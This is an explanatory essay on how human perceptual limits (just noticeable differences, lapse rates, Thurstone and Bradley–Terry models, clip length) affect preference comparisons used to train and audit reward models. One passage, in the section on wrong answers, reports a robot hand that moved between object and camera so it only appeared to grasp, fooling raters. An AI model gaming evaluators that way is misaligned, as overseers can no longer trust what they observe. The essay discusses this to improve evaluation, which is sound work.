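# Perceptual Limits on Human Comparison of Agent Behaviours in Reward Model Audits

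## Trajectories, reward models and the measurement of thresholds

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, by giving it numerical rewards and adjusting it until it collects more of them. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the rewards. A common solution is to show people two examples of the agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a function to a large number of their answers. This function, called a reward model, scores behaviour, and the agent trains on the scores. People often check the finished model the same way, by comparing more pairs.

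Both uses depend on what people can see. When two behaviours differ by less than a person can perceive, the person's choice between them is close to random. Psychologists have measured limits of this kind since the nineteenth century, mostly with lights, weights and lines, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to clips of robots.

### The walking robot

At each moment, a robot learning to walk is in some state (the angles of its joints, its speed, the lean of its body) and takes an action (the forces its motors apply). The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A short part of a trajectory is a segment, which people usually see as a video clip. If the agent is a language model, they read a transcript instead.

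Suppose the reward has three parts, with invented numbers. The robot earns 10 points per second for each metre per second of forward speed. It loses 1 point for every jolt, which covers smoothness, and 1 point per second for every five degrees its body leans, which covers posture. The return of a segment is the sum of its rewards. In clip A, two seconds long, the robot walks at 1.0 metres per second with two jolts and a five-degree lean, so its return is 20 − 2 − 2 = 16. In clip B it walks at 1.1 metres per second with three jolts and the same lean: 22 − 3 − 2 = 17. The return gap is 1 point in B's favour. (Many papers also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The sums here leave it out.)

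Real projects divide walking in much the same way. *MAPL* (2026) uses separate questions about the stability and smoothness of a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, though a language model makes the comparisons from lists of states.

### From answers to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for most later work. Three processes run at the same time. Standard reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. Software cuts pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to match all the answers so far. As the agent improves, people see new behaviour and the reward model changes again.

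The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. They could choose a clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted half for each clip, and the software discarded "can't tell" pairs. The fit used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one clip rises smoothly with its summed score minus the other's. The software favoured pairs on which several separately fitted copies of the reward model disagreed. On a set of simulated robots, agents trained with 700 human answers per task came close to the performance of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give.

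The same loop trains language models, with a prompt and two responses in place of two clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding five points to the score of every robot clip would not change anyone's answer, so a score of 17 means nothing by itself.

### What an audit adds

An audit checks whether a learned reward model scores behaviour as the people concerned would want. One method is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, object that this takes a lot of computing and can lead designers to tune the reward to one algorithm or environment. Other methods compare the reward with the true reward, which nobody has in practice.

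Their alternative, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how closely a person's ranking of behaviours agrees with the ranking of the same behaviours by return. In a driving example, a safe journey has a return of 10, a car that stays parked 0 and a crash −50, so a person who ranks them in that order agrees with the reward completely. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, so agreement on eight pairs out of ten gives 0.6.

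An audit collects human comparisons, as training does, but uses them differently. In training, scattered mistakes partly cancel, and the fitting procedure can allow for some of them. In an audit, every disagreement is a possible fault in the reward model, and somebody has to decide whether the model or the person got it wrong. Training pairs are chosen to improve the fit, while audit pairs should cover behaviour the agent is likely to produce and behaviour where a bad score would do harm. The auditor also needs new answers rather than the training labels, because a model fitted to people's mistakes will match those mistakes.

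Limits of perception can distort the result even when the reward orders every pair correctly. Suppose a person compares ten such pairs and cannot see the difference in four of them. If the person may answer "tie", the coefficient's formula for ties gives 0.77. If the person has to guess, two of the four guesses will be right on average, and the expected coefficient is 0.6. The reward and the person's eyesight are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which answers are allowed.

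*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) also found that the coefficient needs a certain number of comparisons before it reliably predicts which trained racing agents people will prefer. The project's main experiments had collected ten comparisons per round, for at most four rounds. *Reward Auditor* (2025) proposes treating an audit as statistical inference about a model's weaknesses, instead of reporting an accuracy score. That seems right, but the inference still has to account for how often people answer wrongly and how this depends on the size of the difference they are judging.

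### Reading off a threshold

To measure a threshold, an experimenter shows many pairs at each of several sizes of difference and plots the share of correct answers against the size of the difference. This curve is called the psychometric function. In a standard example from *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), people saw two striped patches, one on each side, and reported which had the stronger contrast. They were correct in 82.7% of trials on average, and their "right side" answers, plotted against the contrast difference, formed the usual S-shaped curve. The horizontal axis can also show a non-physical quantity. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes the economists' version, which uses the relative value of two options. For the robot, this is the return gap.

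The answers below are invented. Every pair shows two-second clips that differ only in speed, and the slower robot always walks at 1.0 metres per second.

| Speed difference (m/s) | Return gap (points) | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 57 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 66 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 83 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 92 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 96 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 96 |

The just noticeable difference (JND) is by convention the difference at which people choose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and a perfect score. Here it is 0.15 metres per second, or 3 points of return. Some authors use other percentages, as Simply Psychology's *Just Noticeable Difference (JND) in Psychology* notes, so a JND quoted without its percentage is hard to use.

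Dividing the JND by the size of the thing judged gives the Weber fraction, here 0.15 / 1.0 = 0.15. Weber's law holds that this fraction stays constant, so a robot walking at 2.0 metres per second would have to speed up by 0.30 metres per second for people to notice the change equally well. The law is only approximate, and *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), which measured discrimination for several visual features, found that they differ in how closely they follow it. Tilt, the feature nearest to the robot's posture, had three separate ranges in which people discriminated finely.

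The Weber fraction does not apply directly to return because return, unlike speed, has no true zero. Adding a constant to every clip's return changes no preference, so a "15% difference in return" depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Thresholds for return therefore have to be given in points, under a stated reward function.

Accuracy is 96% in both of the last two rows of the table. The other 4% of answers are wrong however large the difference, because people blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key. This share is called the lapse rate. One easy row is not enough to establish it, since mistakes on the easiest pairs tested may only mean that those pairs were not easy enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts only errors that remain once the curve has levelled off. Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance by assuming that people answer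 at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so this amounts to a lapse rate of 5%.

Ignoring lapses can greatly distort the fitted slope of a psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill give an example in *The psychometric function I* with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer answers every trial in the easiest block correctly until the last, when they blink and guess wrong. If the curve has to reach 100%, that one answer cuts its fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit allows for a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062. An analyst who ignored lapses would therefore conclude that the observer was much worse at judging fine differences.

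### Sensitivity and criterion

When a comparison includes a tie button, two people who see a 2-point gap equally well may still answer differently, one pressing "tie" and the other picking a side. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates sensitivity (d′), the distance between two internal signals in units of their noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence a person requires before giving a particular answer. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the share of events people detect is not enough to distinguish them: it falls both when people see less well and when they become more cautious. False alarms help to separate the two cases, because they increase with poorer sensitivity but decrease with caution.

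Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, measured this by asking people busy with another task whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, about 71% said yes when an unexpected object had appeared, and about 7% said yes when nothing had. Converting each rate into standard deviations of a normal curve and subtracting, 0.55 − (−1.45), gives a sensitivity of about 2.0. The criterion was 0.45, which means people leaned towards saying no. In another experiment, 63.6% of those who said they had noticed nothing still picked the side on which a line had appeared, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

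A "tie" is weak evidence that a person saw no difference. The gap in value below which someone answers "about equal" or "can't decide" is the indifference threshold, and it can be well above the just noticeable difference (JND). It also depends on the instructions. Christiano and colleagues asked some of their contractors to use "can't tell" as little as possible, in effect asking them to change their criterion for answering, which does not improve their sensitivity to differences.

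### Three reasons for a "wrong" answer

A person who picks clip A when clip B has the higher return may not have seen the difference. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) include this in their account of label noise in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, in which an evaluator easily separates starkly different trajectories but struggles with very similar ones. In that case, the remedy is to make the difference easier to see, with larger gaps or slower playback, or to collect many more answers to the same question.

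A person may also see every difference between two clips and value those differences differently from the reward. Someone may care more about one extra jolt than about a tenth of a metre per second. People may also judge by something other than summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 at its goal. In their example, one clip has the higher sum and the other shows the better driving. A person who judges by regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available, picks the better driving. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. *SP3O* (2026) notes that people may prefer one of two clips with equal sums because of its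 final state and action. Watching more closely will not change answers of this kind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried displaying the relevant quantities, training the raters and rewording the question, and each shifted answers towards at least one of the rules they tested. But if the person does put smoothness first, the reward needs correcting, and an audit is meant to find this kind of disagreement.

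*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes how two gaits of a legged robot can look quite different and still be equally good or equally bad. People then hesitate because they have no preference to report, and this hesitation is easy to mistake for an inability to see the difference.

The third possibility is that the clip did not show the difference. The usual rewards for simulated robots penalise large motor forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because viewers cannot see those forces. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More raters would have made the same mistake. Adding thick white lines to the picture helped because people could then judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies the general problem and urges researchers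 to make sure that evaluators fully observe what happened.

A plain choice between A and B does not reveal which of these occurred, but a second question often can. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes choosing what one prefers from judging which option has more of some attribute. A judgement question such as "Which robot walked faster?" has a correct answer, while a preference question such as "Which is better?" may not. A person who gets the speed right and still picks the slower robot has seen the difference and weighed it differently. If the person gets the speed wrong, an analyst can check whether the video contained enough information to tell which robot was faster.

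Training results are a poor way to measure perceptual thresholds. On most of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried, agents trained on human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of error-free synthetic answers. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible causes, but the learning curves cannot show how much each contributed.

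An auditor needs to know the smallest return gap that people detect reliably, and for which features of behaviour. "Reliably" can mean 75% correct when people have to choose. The features matter because equal return gaps may not be equally visible. In the robot's reward, a gap of 3 points over two seconds could come from a speed difference of 0.15 metres per second, three jolts, or a lean of seven and a half degrees, and a person who spots the jolts at once may not notice the difference in speed. Measuring these thresholds requires a known reward function, pairs of trajectories that differ in one feature at a time, and enough answers at each gap to plot accuracy against gap size.

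## Theory: what noisy comparisons reveal about reward

In the invented table of walking speeds, accuracy rose gradually with the size of the difference. A fixed limit of vision would have produced a jump, with guesses below the limit and perfect answers above it. The standard explanation for the gradual rise is that a person's impression of the same clip varies from one viewing to the next. This variation causes mistakes, but under some assumptions it also makes it possible to estimate the size of a difference from how often people answer correctly.

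### Two noisy impressions

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) gave the idea its usual form. Thurstone supposed that each time a person inspects a weight or a sample of handwriting, they form an internal value for its heaviness or excellence. This value fluctuates around an average, and he called the standard deviation of the fluctuation the discriminal dispersion. A person comparing two things picks the one with the larger value at that moment.

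Suppose the internal values of clips A and B follow normal curves. Their averages differ by D, their dispersions are σA and σB, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The difference between the two values then also follows a normal curve, with average D and variance σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB. The person picks A whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(A chosen) = Φ(D / √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)),

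where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, to recover D from the observed proportion of choices.

His simplest case, Case V, has equal dispersions and no correlation. The square root becomes √2 × σ. Since D/σ is the sensitivity d′, the law reduces to

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2).

For 75% correct, the value inside Φ must be 0.674, so d′ is 0.674 × √2, or about 0.95. The √2 appears because both impressions are noisy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the same formula, with an example in which a d′ of 2 corresponds to 92% correct. They also point out that a forced choice involves no criterion, because the person only has to find the larger of two values. This holds if the person does not start out favouring one side of the screen. Adding a "tie" button brings the criterion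 back.

The correlation r is usually left out of the formula, but it affects how often people choose correctly. Thurstone described a reader in a generous mood who sees more excellence than usual in both samples of handwriting. The shared error cancels when the reader compares them. If r is 0.5, a gap that would give 75% correct choices without correlation gives 83%. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine sample makes the other look worse. Thurstone guessed that both effects would be small for complicated specimens compared in pairs, which would include most clips of robots.

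Thurstone defined his scale by spacing the stimuli so that the impressions of each would follow a normal curve, and he noted that this can fail. A spacing that produces a normal curve for one stimulus should also do so for others close enough to be confused with it.

### The Bradley–Terry version

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. If Δ is the return of clip A minus the return of clip B,

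P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The parameter β measures how consistently a person follows the return. Answers are random at β = 0 and almost always correct when β is very large. At 75% correct, the odds of a right answer are 3 to 1, so exp(βΔ) = 3 and the JND is (ln 3)/β. With β = 1, the JND is about 1.10 reward units. The walking robot's JND of 3 points corresponds to a β of about 0.37, ignoring lapses.

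Each further JND triples the odds, so a gap of two JNDs gives odds of 9 to 1. The table compares these odds with those under Thurstone's Case V when the two curves are matched at one JND.

| Gap in JNDs | Correct, Bradley–Terry | Correct, Thurstone Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The choice between the two formulas hardly matters for small gaps, but they predict quite different numbers of mistakes for large ones. At four JNDs, one predicts about 12 mistakes per thousand comparisons and the other predicts 3 or 4. In practice, slips and inattention easily hide that difference.

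### Adding lapses and an "about equal" button

Psychologists allow for slips with a general psychometric function, which Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, borrow to model which examples experts choose to label:

Ψ = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F.

Here γ is the share of correct answers that guessing produces (0.5 with two options), λ is the lapse rate, and F rises from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. For a Bradley–Terry chooser who slips equally often in both directions, this becomes

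P(A chosen) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The JND is now ln((0.75 − λ)/(0.25 − λ))/β. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, so λ = 0.05, which raises the JND from 1.10 to 1.25 reward units at β = 1. If half the answers are random, λ reaches 0.25 and no reward gap is large enough for 75% correct, so the JND does not exist.

Ignoring lapses distorts a reward model much as it distorted the slope in Wichmann and Hill's example. Under the plain formula, with β = 1 and a gap of 10 points, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 22,000, so fitting may shrink the gap to accommodate one careless click. With λ = 0.05, the chance is about 1 in 20.

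Many studies also let people say that two clips are about equal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, model this with a threshold δ, building on earlier work on indifference in choice models. With β = 1, the formulas are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

For other values of β, βΔ replaces Δ. The three probabilities add up to 1, and δ = 0 gives back the Bradley–Terry formula. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their simulations. A person then answers "about equal" only 46% of the time when two clips have equal returns. When A is 1 point better, a person picks A 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and B 12%. So δ is a soft threshold, the gap at which a person picks the better clip half the time. Answers that name a clip are more accurate than forced answers. At a gap of 1 point, 81% of them are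 correct, compared with 73% of forced answers.

It makes more sense to read δ as reluctance to choose a clip than as the "minimum perceivable difference", which is what Bıyık and colleagues call it. They describe a person with δ = 0 as always perceiving the difference, but that person always names a clip while still making Bradley–Terry mistakes and still having a JND of 1.10.

An experimenter can measure δ by showing the same clip twice, because the expected share of "about equal" answers is then tanh(δ/2), whatever the value of β. The experimenter can then estimate β from pairs with known gaps.

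### Indifference does not add up

Someone can judge A about equal to B, and B about equal to C, yet still prefer A to C. Economists commonly assumed that indifference was transitive, which would rule this out. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, argued that this assumption requires people to discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, which they do not. His example was someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, the person cannot tell any cup from the next and is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

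A semiorder is a preference ordering that allows for this. A person prefers the higher-valued option only if the difference in value exceeds a threshold, and is otherwise indifferent. With a threshold of 3 points, a rational and careful person comparing three robot clips with returns of 20, 22 and 24 would call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first.

If someone collects only the neighbouring comparisons, a reward model fitted by counting each tie as half a vote for each clip will give all three clips the same score, because nothing in the data separates them. An audit of successive versions of an agent can fail in the same way. If every version is 2 points worse than the one before, people may call each neighbouring pair equal even though the tenth update leaves the agent 20 points below the original. Comparing the newest version with the original,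 as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

Semiorders leave out random error. They assume that a person always reports indifference when the difference between two options is below a threshold, and always prefers the better option when it is above. If that person had to guess below the threshold, their accuracy would jump from 50% to 100% at the threshold, but real psychometric functions have no such step. The soft threshold in the "about equal" formulas combines a semiorder's threshold with random error.

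### What choice frequencies add

Suppose clips A, B and C have returns of 16, 17 and 27. A person who never makes mistakes prefers B to A and C to B every time. The answers would be the same if C's return were 18, so they show the order of the returns but not the distances between them.

Now suppose the person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 and answers each question many times. B beats A in 73% of trials, while C beats B in practically all of them. If C's return were 18, it would beat B in only 73%. Turning the formula round gives the gap from the proportion p of choices:

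Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of data can establish about reward, given unlimited answers. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, comparisons between all possible segments determine the reward of every step the environment allows. Noiseless comparisons determine less, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the answers. In some environments, any transformation that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero also leaves the answers unchanged.

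The result for noisy answers requires a very wide range of comparisons, including some that nobody would show to a rater in practice, such as a single step against an empty segment. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the probability of any answer. When β is unknown, answer frequencies determine the reward differences between clips only up to a common scale factor.

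Knowing only the order of outcomes is sometimes not enough to choose the best behaviour. Suppose one gait always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 or 0 with equal chances. The second averages 6, so the steady gait is better. If the best outcome were worth 100 instead of 12, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the risky gait would average 50. Skalse and colleagues note that in environments that involve chance, even consistent comparisons can be too ambiguous to identify the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* contains a related proof that, in some environments, if people choose by summed reward without error, no model of their preferences can recover a reward function equivalent to theirs.

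All this depends on the noise having the assumed shape. If a rater picked the worse clip 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, the formula would give a gap of about 2.2 points at β = 1 for every pair, whether the real one was half a point or fifty. Pooling answers from many people adds another problem. A 75% majority could mean that everyone finds the pair hard to judge, or that three quarters of the raters care about speed and a quarter about smoothness, with no one in doubt. Thurstone recognised this and allowed pooling only if the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices".

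Proportions near 100% also give imprecise estimates of the reward gap. Thurstone's example is that an observed proportion of 0.99 should be weighted differently from one of 0.55. With 100 answers per pair and β = 1, changing one answer lowers the estimated gap from 4.6 to 3.9 points when the proportion is 0.99, but only from 0.20 to 0.16 when it is 0.55.

Other evidence suggests that noise simply does harm. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained small neural networks on comparison data corrupted to different degrees, then tested them on clean data. More noise led to higher and more variable regret under both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. The paper suggests that practitioners may need to filter out ambiguous pairs.

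The two findings are compatible. The identification results assume unlimited answers, whereas the experiment had a finite dataset, and extra noise increases the number of answers needed. For a given gap and a known β, a single answer carries the most information about the gap's size when people get the pair right about 92% of the time. With more noise the answers are too random, and with much less they become unanimous. Filtering out every pair on which people disagree therefore seems unwise if the reward model has to learn how much better one behaviour is, but more sensible if only the order matters.

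### Are all just noticeable differences equal?

The Bradley–Terry JND is ln 3/β at every level of return. This is a version of an assumption made much earlier by Gustav Fechner, whose *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) founded the experimental study of perception. Fechner proposed measuring large subjective differences by adding up small ones, and assumed that all JNDs within one kind of stimulus are subjectively equal. *Fechnerian Scaling* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2021) shows how this assumption relates to Weber's law. Together, the assumption and the law imply that the subjective distance between magnitudes a and b is proportional to log(b/a).

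For the walking robot, whose Weber fraction is 0.15, this makes the steps from 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and from 2.0 to 4.0 about five JNDs each. In a two-second clip, the first step adds 20 points of reward and the second adds 40. People's choices would depend on the ratio of the speeds, while the reward depends on the difference. As the robot went from 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second, the JND would double from 3 points to 6, and β would have to fall from 0.37 to 0.18. A reward model with a single β, fitted to slow robots, would estimate a 6-point gap between fast ones as 3 points.

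Critics have long said that Fechner's derivation contradicts itself because he combined equal JNDs with Weber's law and then replaced small finite steps with infinitesimal ones. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, the resulting formula makes each JND only 0.93 times as large as he had assumed. Dzhafarov and Colonius reply that Fechner started from the principle that a subjective difference depends only on the ratio of the two magnitudes. If Weber's law is also true, equal JNDs follow as a theorem. This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to show that the ratio principle is true of the stimulus in question. Evidence against Fechner often comes from asking people to rate the strength of their sensations directly, a procedure that Dzhafarov and Colonius think he would have rejected.

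Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* raises a more damaging objection for reward models. He imagined three samples of handwriting, each harder to judge than the one before, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The second is 1 unit better than the first, and the third is 1.5 units better than the second. Judges would choose correctly 71% of the time in both comparisons, because the noise grows in proportion to the gap. An analyst who treated all just noticeable differences (JNDs) as equal would wrongly conclude that the two gaps were the same size.

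Conversely, two samples can have the same average excellence while one is much more ambiguous. Thurstone estimated that the clear one might beat a poorer sample 90% or 95% of the time, and the ambiguous one only 70% or 80%. With robots, the ambiguous sample could be a clip in which a table hides the legs. If the rates are 95% and 75%, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 puts the clear clip 2.9 points above the poorer one and the ambiguous clip only 1.1 points above it, even though people who compare the two directly split evenly.

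That inconsistency is useful because it shows up in the data. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C should add up to the log-odds for A over C. If they clearly do not, the clips may differ in how hard they are to judge. Auditors can then estimate the dispersions instead of assuming they are equal, but this needs at least four clips and many comparisons of every pair. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, which experimenters made identical in appearance and kept at one temperature. He thought equal dispersions were unlikely for English compositions. Agent transcripts and most robot videos are probably closer to the compositions.

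### From perceptual thresholds to reward

Fechner's problem becomes easier to handle one feature at a time. Bıyık and colleagues, like many robotics researchers, write the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from obstacles. Let w be the weight of one feature and t the smallest change in it that people notice, meaning the JND in the feature's own units. If two clips differ only in that feature, the smallest visible difference in reward is

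w × t,

ignoring the sign of w. For a reward that is not a weighted sum, the slope of the reward at that point can stand in for w. Laboratory measurements of Weber fractions give a starting value for t.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every jolt, as before, and also gains 4 points for every centimetre its feet clear the ground, because low feet catch on carpets. The thresholds are invented.

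| Feature | Weight | JND | Smallest visible reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolts | 1 point per jolt | 1 jolt | 1 point |
| Foot clearance | 4 points per cm | 1.5 cm | 6 points |

A clearance difference worth 5 points is below the threshold, while a single jolt worth 1 point is at it. If clearance earned only 0.1 points per centimetre, people would see it just as poorly, but the smallest visible difference would be worth 0.15 points, which is too little to matter. A feature is therefore dangerous when it has a large weight and people see it poorly.

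When both features differ, the result of the comparison depends on how the viewer deals with the one they can hardly see. If the feet clear the ground by 1 centimetre more in clip A than in clip B, but A has two more jolts, A's return is higher by 4 − 2 = 2 points.

One kind of viewer knows that clearance matters and tries to give it the right weight. If the errors in judging the two features are independent, their variances add, and the JND for total return is the square root of the sum of the squared w × t values. Here it is √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1 points. This viewer picks A, the better clip, 59% of the time. Including the poorly seen feature also makes judgements of the well-seen one less accurate. When the clips differ only by a single jolt, accuracy drops from 75% to 54%, because the viewer perceives differences in clearance that aren't there.

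Another viewer stops trying to judge clearance and only counts jolts. On jolts alone B is ahead by 2 points, or two JNDs, so this viewer picks B 91% of the time. These answers are consistent but mostly wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula they would count as strong evidence that B is better, and collecting more of them would only make that mistake look more certain.

The second viewer is worse for an audit. If the reward model is right about clearance, such viewers will confidently disagree with it, and the auditor may "correct" a good model. If the model learned from similar viewers, it will ignore clearance too, and the audit will show excellent agreement. Neither result shows that the answers omit a feature worth 4 points per centimetre. An auditor has to look for such features beforehand, by multiplying weights and thresholds or by asking people directly which robot lifted its feet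 higher.

### Longer clips

Making clips longer is an obvious way to help people see small differences. Suppose one robot earns slightly more than another at every step, by a constant amount g. After T steps the return gap is g × T. If the viewer's impression of each step has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the viewer adds up the impressions perfectly, the noise in each total is σ√T. Sensitivity is therefore

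d′ = gT / (σ√T) = (g/σ)√T.

Making a clip four times as long doubles sensitivity, so the smallest detectable gap per step halves. The smallest detectable gap in total return still doubles, because the clip covers four times as many steps. If the JND is 3 points for a 25-step clip, it is 6 points for a 100-step clip of the same kind. A threshold in points must therefore be stated with the clip length.

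Bradley–Terry with a fixed β predicts a larger benefit from longer clips than perfect adding does, because its log-odds of a correct answer grow with the total gap, and so in proportion to T. Real viewers may not even add perfectly. Some may judge by the last part of the clip. Others may let earlier steps fade, so that after each new step the accumulated impression keeps only a fraction a of its strength. With fading, sensitivity can never exceed (g/σ) × √((1 + a)/(1 − a)), however long the clip. If a is 0.96, this limit equals the sensitivity of perfect adding over 49 steps.

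The table sets accuracy at 75% for 25-step clips in every case and shows the effect of lengthening them.

| Steps | Bradley–Terry, fixed β | Perfect adding | Fading, a = 0.96 | Last 25 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 84% | 75% |

If an error persists through a clip, making the clip longer doesn't improve sensitivity, just as it doesn't when people judge only the last 25 steps. If an awkward camera angle makes a robot look faster than it is, the error repeats at every step, so the total error grows with T, as the real gap does.

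The differences between the columns matter for any dataset that mixes clip lengths. If viewers use only the last 25 steps, a reward model with a fixed β will assign the same total reward gap to 100-step clips compared with 75% accuracy as to 25-step clips compared with 75% accuracy, so its estimated gap per step for the 100-step clips will be a quarter of the true one. Fitting β separately for each clip length would reveal this error if the true returns are known for some of the pairs.

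Longer clips can also make comparisons less accurate. A single extra jolt adds the same amount to the return gap whatever the clip's length, but noise from the other steps grows with length. If viewers add up rewards perfectly, a jolt that yields 75% correct answers in 25-step clips yields only 63% in 100-step clips. For brief events, it is better to show a short clip around the event or to ask viewers to count jolts and ignore everything else.

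## Laboratory measurements of how finely people see motion, time and rare events

The smallest visible difference in reward is a feature's weight multiplied by its JND, but the JNDs in the walking-robot examples were made up. Vision researchers have measured real ones for speed, changes of speed and motion towards the viewer. Most of their displays show drifting dots or lines, because an experimenter can change a dot's speed without changing anything else about it. Changing a walking robot's speed also changes other aspects of its movement, so the measured JNDs are only a starting point for robots.

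### Speed

Vision researchers measure speed in degrees of visual angle per second because they are interested in how fast an image crosses the eye. A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide. In a typical experiment, people watch two patches of moving dots and report which is faster. Mueller and Timney (2016), in *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns*, put the usual Weber fraction for speed at 4 to 7%, less than half the hypothetical 15% in the walking robot example.

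That is probably too optimistic for most viewers. López-Moliner (2025), in *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion*, notes that the lowest thresholds often come from a few highly trained people, and suggests that an earlier estimate of 15 to 30% may be closer to the general population. Manning, Thomas and Braddick (2018), in *Can speed be judged independent of direction?*, tested people who were new to such experiments. Two patches appeared side by side for 300 milliseconds, one always moving at 6 degrees per second. When both moved in the same direction, the average Weber fraction in one group of twelve was 20%, which is the speed difference at which people answer correctly 84% of the time. On the same curve, 75% accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 13%. Even these people had first done well over a hundred practice trials with feedback, which is more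 than most annotators get.

In *How does the human visual system compare the speeds of spatially separated objects?*, Danilova, Takahashi and Mollon (2020) found a much higher threshold in 19 people they tested briefly. One patch had to move about 40% faster than the other for people to choose correctly 79% of the time. The patches appeared for only 180 milliseconds, to the side of where people were looking, so the task was more like glancing than proper viewing.

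In their main experiments, the thresholds of five highly trained observers stayed about the same whether the two patches touched or lay 10 degrees apart, as long as both were equally far from the point of gaze. Touching patches may even have been slightly harder to compare. An auditor can therefore leave a gap between two clips without much loss of precision.

The direction of movement may matter more. The trained observers did about equally well when the patches moved in different directions, but Manning and colleagues generally found that people made finer judgements when the directions matched. Danilova and colleagues suggest that training and constant feedback explain the difference. Direction also biased judgements in one of the experiments with inexperienced people, where diagonal motion at about 5.4 or 5.5 degrees per second looked as fast as vertical motion at 6. If something similar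 happens with robots, a camera angle could add about 9 to 12% to a robot's apparent speed. It seems sensible to film both robots from the same angle, walking in the same direction.

People judge speed less precisely when movement is slow. Lee, Ales and Harris (2019), in *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth*, report from earlier work that people do best between 4 and 64 degrees per second. In experiments where the best thresholds were around 5%, the threshold rose towards 8 or 9% below 2 degrees per second and approached 18% at 0.5. One likely reason is that part of the error is a fixed amount, which is a larger share of a slow speed. López-Moliner estimated this fixed part from people's eye movements and found it much larger than the part that grows with speed.

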